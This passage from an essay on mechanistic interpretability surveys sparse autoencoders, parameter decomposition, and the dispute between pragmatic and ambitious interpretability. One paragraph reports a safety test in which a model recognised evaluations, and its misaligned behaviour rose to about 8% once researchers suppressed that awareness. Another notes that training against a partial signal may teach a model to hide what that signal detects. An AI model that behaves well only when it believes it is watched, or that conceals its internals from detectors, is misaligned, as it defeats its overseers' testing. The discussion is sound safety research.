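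Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector inside the network as a sum of a few features. The approximation error is significant and "shows no signs of going away". Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error. This suggests that the error contains more than noise and that an explanation that ignores it omits real parts of the computation.

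Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements for the parts: they should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should be simple. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version of the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 Small. They write each weight matrix as

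```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ
```

Each piece measures how much of its input lies in the direction v and writes that amount in the direction u, so it has no effect on an input with no component along v. There can be more pieces than dimensions, which allows for superposition. Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the pieces, so the equation always holds exactly. Training keeps Δ small and requires the network to work without it.

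A second network estimates which pieces matter for each input. If the estimate is right, we should be able to remove any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, without changing the output. With 1,000 unimportant pieces, there are 2^1000 combinations even if we only remove pieces completely. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests random combinations, while Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ones. In the post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write that this harder test made an important difference and that it casts doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.

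The method can also split attention into pieces that span several heads, which has been difficult with transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it balances the number of active parts against accuracy better than transcoders do. They used their results to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emoticons, which is some evidence that they had identified the relevant weights correctly.

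This is probably the closest approach so far to a complete account of a language model's weights, but pieces that add up to the weights are only part of a complete description. A person still has to work out what each piece does and how the pieces combine, and Bushnaq and colleagues have done this for only some of the model's behaviours. A comment in the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also points out that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if they were all active on every token.

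*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies a related idea to larger models. It reports smaller circuits in GPT-2 and in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, and its decompositions can replace all of a model's attention and MLP matrices after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning, like removing layer normalisation, means the result describes a slightly different model.

### Knowledge that cannot be shortened

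Better methods can't make every description short. Suppose a language model has learned the birthdays of a million people. One line of code can describe the lookup by name, but predicting the model's answers also requires a table with a million rows, which would fill 20,000 pages at 50 rows to a page. Since birthdays follow almost no pattern, each takes about log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits to specify, so any description that predicts all of them needs about 8.5 million bits, or roughly one megabyte.

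We could treat tables like this as data and extract only the program that uses them. That seems reasonable for birthdays, but data and program are harder to separate when the knowledge affects how the model reasons. Google DeepMind's team thinks networks combine a clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, with "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also matter for performance. A description that treated these heuristics as data might leave out much of the algorithm. Gao and colleagues also think more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

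Short programs may still describe parts of a language model's computation. The best candidate is the induction head, the mechanism in Huang and colleagues' copying program. But language models often show self-repair, where other parts compensate when an intervention removes one. An important part can then look unnecessary, which makes it hard to confirm that only the induction head contributes to the answer.

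### The dispute over full understanding

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the mod-113 transformer, has become sceptical of complete descriptions. Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

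The team's priority is making sure the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years, in which case the first dangerous systems would probably resemble today's language models. It therefore recommends choosing a concrete task related to safety, trying simple methods first, and judging every method by its results on the task.

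Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its internal vectors associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test. However, Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused the bad behaviour. The team considers this unlikely, but a fuller account of the mechanism would help settle the question.

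The team's own experience also counted against the ambitious goal. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers based on them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. The team adds that language models now use tools and write long chains of reasoning, so the algorithm that needs explaining spans many runs of the network.

Leo Gao, who also led the work on sparse transformers, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) a few days later. He argues that by understanding a model's mechanism, we can tell apart explanations that fit the same behaviour, for example when a model may be hiding its intentions. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks we can trust a safety method to keep working only if we know why it works. He proposes an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a goal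 for the field.

Gao says progress towards full understanding is measurable even without a precise definition of it. Researchers can replace parts of a network with simulations based on explanations of those parts, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance drops. On the strictest versions of these tests, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far current descriptions are from complete.

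One reply to Gao argues that full understanding is unattainable because a model reflects more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Looking up details only as needed doesn't solve the problem, because being sure of even one answer still requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change it. The reply adds that if Gao would accept good but inconclusive arguments, it isn't clear how his goal differs from the pragmatic one. This objection seems right for large language models but weaker for small networks, where researchers can sometimes check every input or prove a bound.

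Another reply supports Gao, arguing that training a model against a signal from a partial method may teach it to hide what the signal detects. Full understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause. A critic of Google DeepMind's position adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

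Part of the disagreement is about how much of the work AI systems can take over. Google DeepMind says that agents already do some interpretability investigations, and Gao's supporter hopes that they will do much of the ambitious work. Gao and colleagues suspect that these agents mainly lack good units of analysis, which sparse circuits could provide. Automation would make a description easier to find, but not shorter. If only another AI system can understand the whole description, people have to trust that system's account of it.

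ARC thinks that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers fully understanding AlgZoo's tiny networks practically a prerequisite for understanding language models. But ARC's long-term aim is an algorithm that can estimate any quantity of interest from a network's weights, whether or not a person can follow the calculation. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.
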